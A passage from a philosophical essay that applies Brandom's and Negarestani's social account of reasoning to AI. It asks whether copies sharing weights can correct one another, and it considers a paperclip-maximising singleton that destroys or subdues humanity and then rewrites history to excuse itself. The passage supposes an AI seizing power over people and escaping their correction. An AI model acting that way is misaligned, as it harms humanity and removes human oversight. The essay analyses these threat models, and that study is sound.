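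Copies of a model share one set of weights, the numbers that training fixes. Brandom requires that the recogniser and the recognised be distinct individuals, so it matters whether two copies are distinct enough. His account of a self suggests a test. Ada had to give up one of her claims when she called the same paint red and green. If she says it is red and Ben says it is green, at least one of them is wrong, but neither has contradicted themselves. Two copies that have worked on different parts of a proof have the same training but have since processed different material, so they can disagree as Ada and Ben do.

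People outside the group might still treat the copies as one speaker, even if the copies treat one another as separate speakers. British cabinet ministers similarly argue in private and then defend a single policy in public, and anyone may hold all of them to it.

So copies that share weights can still hold one another to account, but the sharing limits how well they can do it. Suppose each copy misses ten of every hundred flawed steps in a proof, five by chance and five because training has left every copy unable to detect them. A second copy will catch nearly all of those missed by chance, but even ten thousand copies will miss the other five. If Ben discovers that Ada confuses red with green, he can still trust his own eyes, but a copy that finds such a fault in another copy probably has it too.

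Software that verifies every step of a proof can catch mistakes the copies share, but nobody has software that verifies goals. Ten thousand copies of the paperclip-maker might argue about wire and correct one another's arithmetic without ever raising Ada's question about why anyone should want so many paperclips. They would share a blind spot about their goal, much like the one about the five flawed steps. Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton might increase its internal diversity, but he expects it to do so only where that helps it reach its goals.

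These copies would pose a difficulty for Negarestani. If they can challenge one another effectively, they satisfy even the strict constitutive claim, yet they are also very nearly the single-minded maximiser that the claim was supposed to exclude. If they cannot, because one controller deletes any copy that objects, the strict claim implies that they do not reason at all, even though they would go on making paperclips.

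### After the others have gone

The remaining case is an AI that learns to reason among others and then destroys or subdues them. The developmental claim doesn't rule this out, because the AI has already had the social learning that the claim requires. The mild constitutive claim doesn't rule it out either, for the same reason that Crusoe could keep counting the days while alone on his island.

The maintenance claim at least implies that the machine's actions would eventually damage its own reasoning, because nobody would be left to tell it when it was wrong. But the decline might take centuries. The machine could also foresee it and build other machines to argue with, which would restore the benefits of company without bringing back any people.

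Only the strict constitutive claim rules out a singleton, and it has an odd implication. When the last of the others died, the machine would stop being a reasoner, even though nothing inside it had changed and its factories were still running. Subduing the others might have the same effect. They could still complain that the machine had broken its word, but recognition would not be mutual if the machine no longer accepted anyone's right to complain. A machine that believed the strict claim and wanted to remain a reasoner would therefore have some reason to keep an equal, but it would need only one, which could be another machine.

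The surviving machine would also write the history. Recollection, as Brandom describes it, includes forgiving earlier members of a community for what they got wrong. McManus, in *A Review of A Spirit of Trust*, complains that such a philosophy interprets and forgives the world without aspiring to change it, and that people who want others to forget past violence would welcome it. A machine and its descendants could easily describe the end of humanity as a regrettable stage in the growth of mind. Brandom does require more than this. In the passage McManus quotes, those who forgive a deed must do something about its consequences as well as retell it. But once humanity was gone, the machines could do very little about the consequences, and no human could dispute their retelling.
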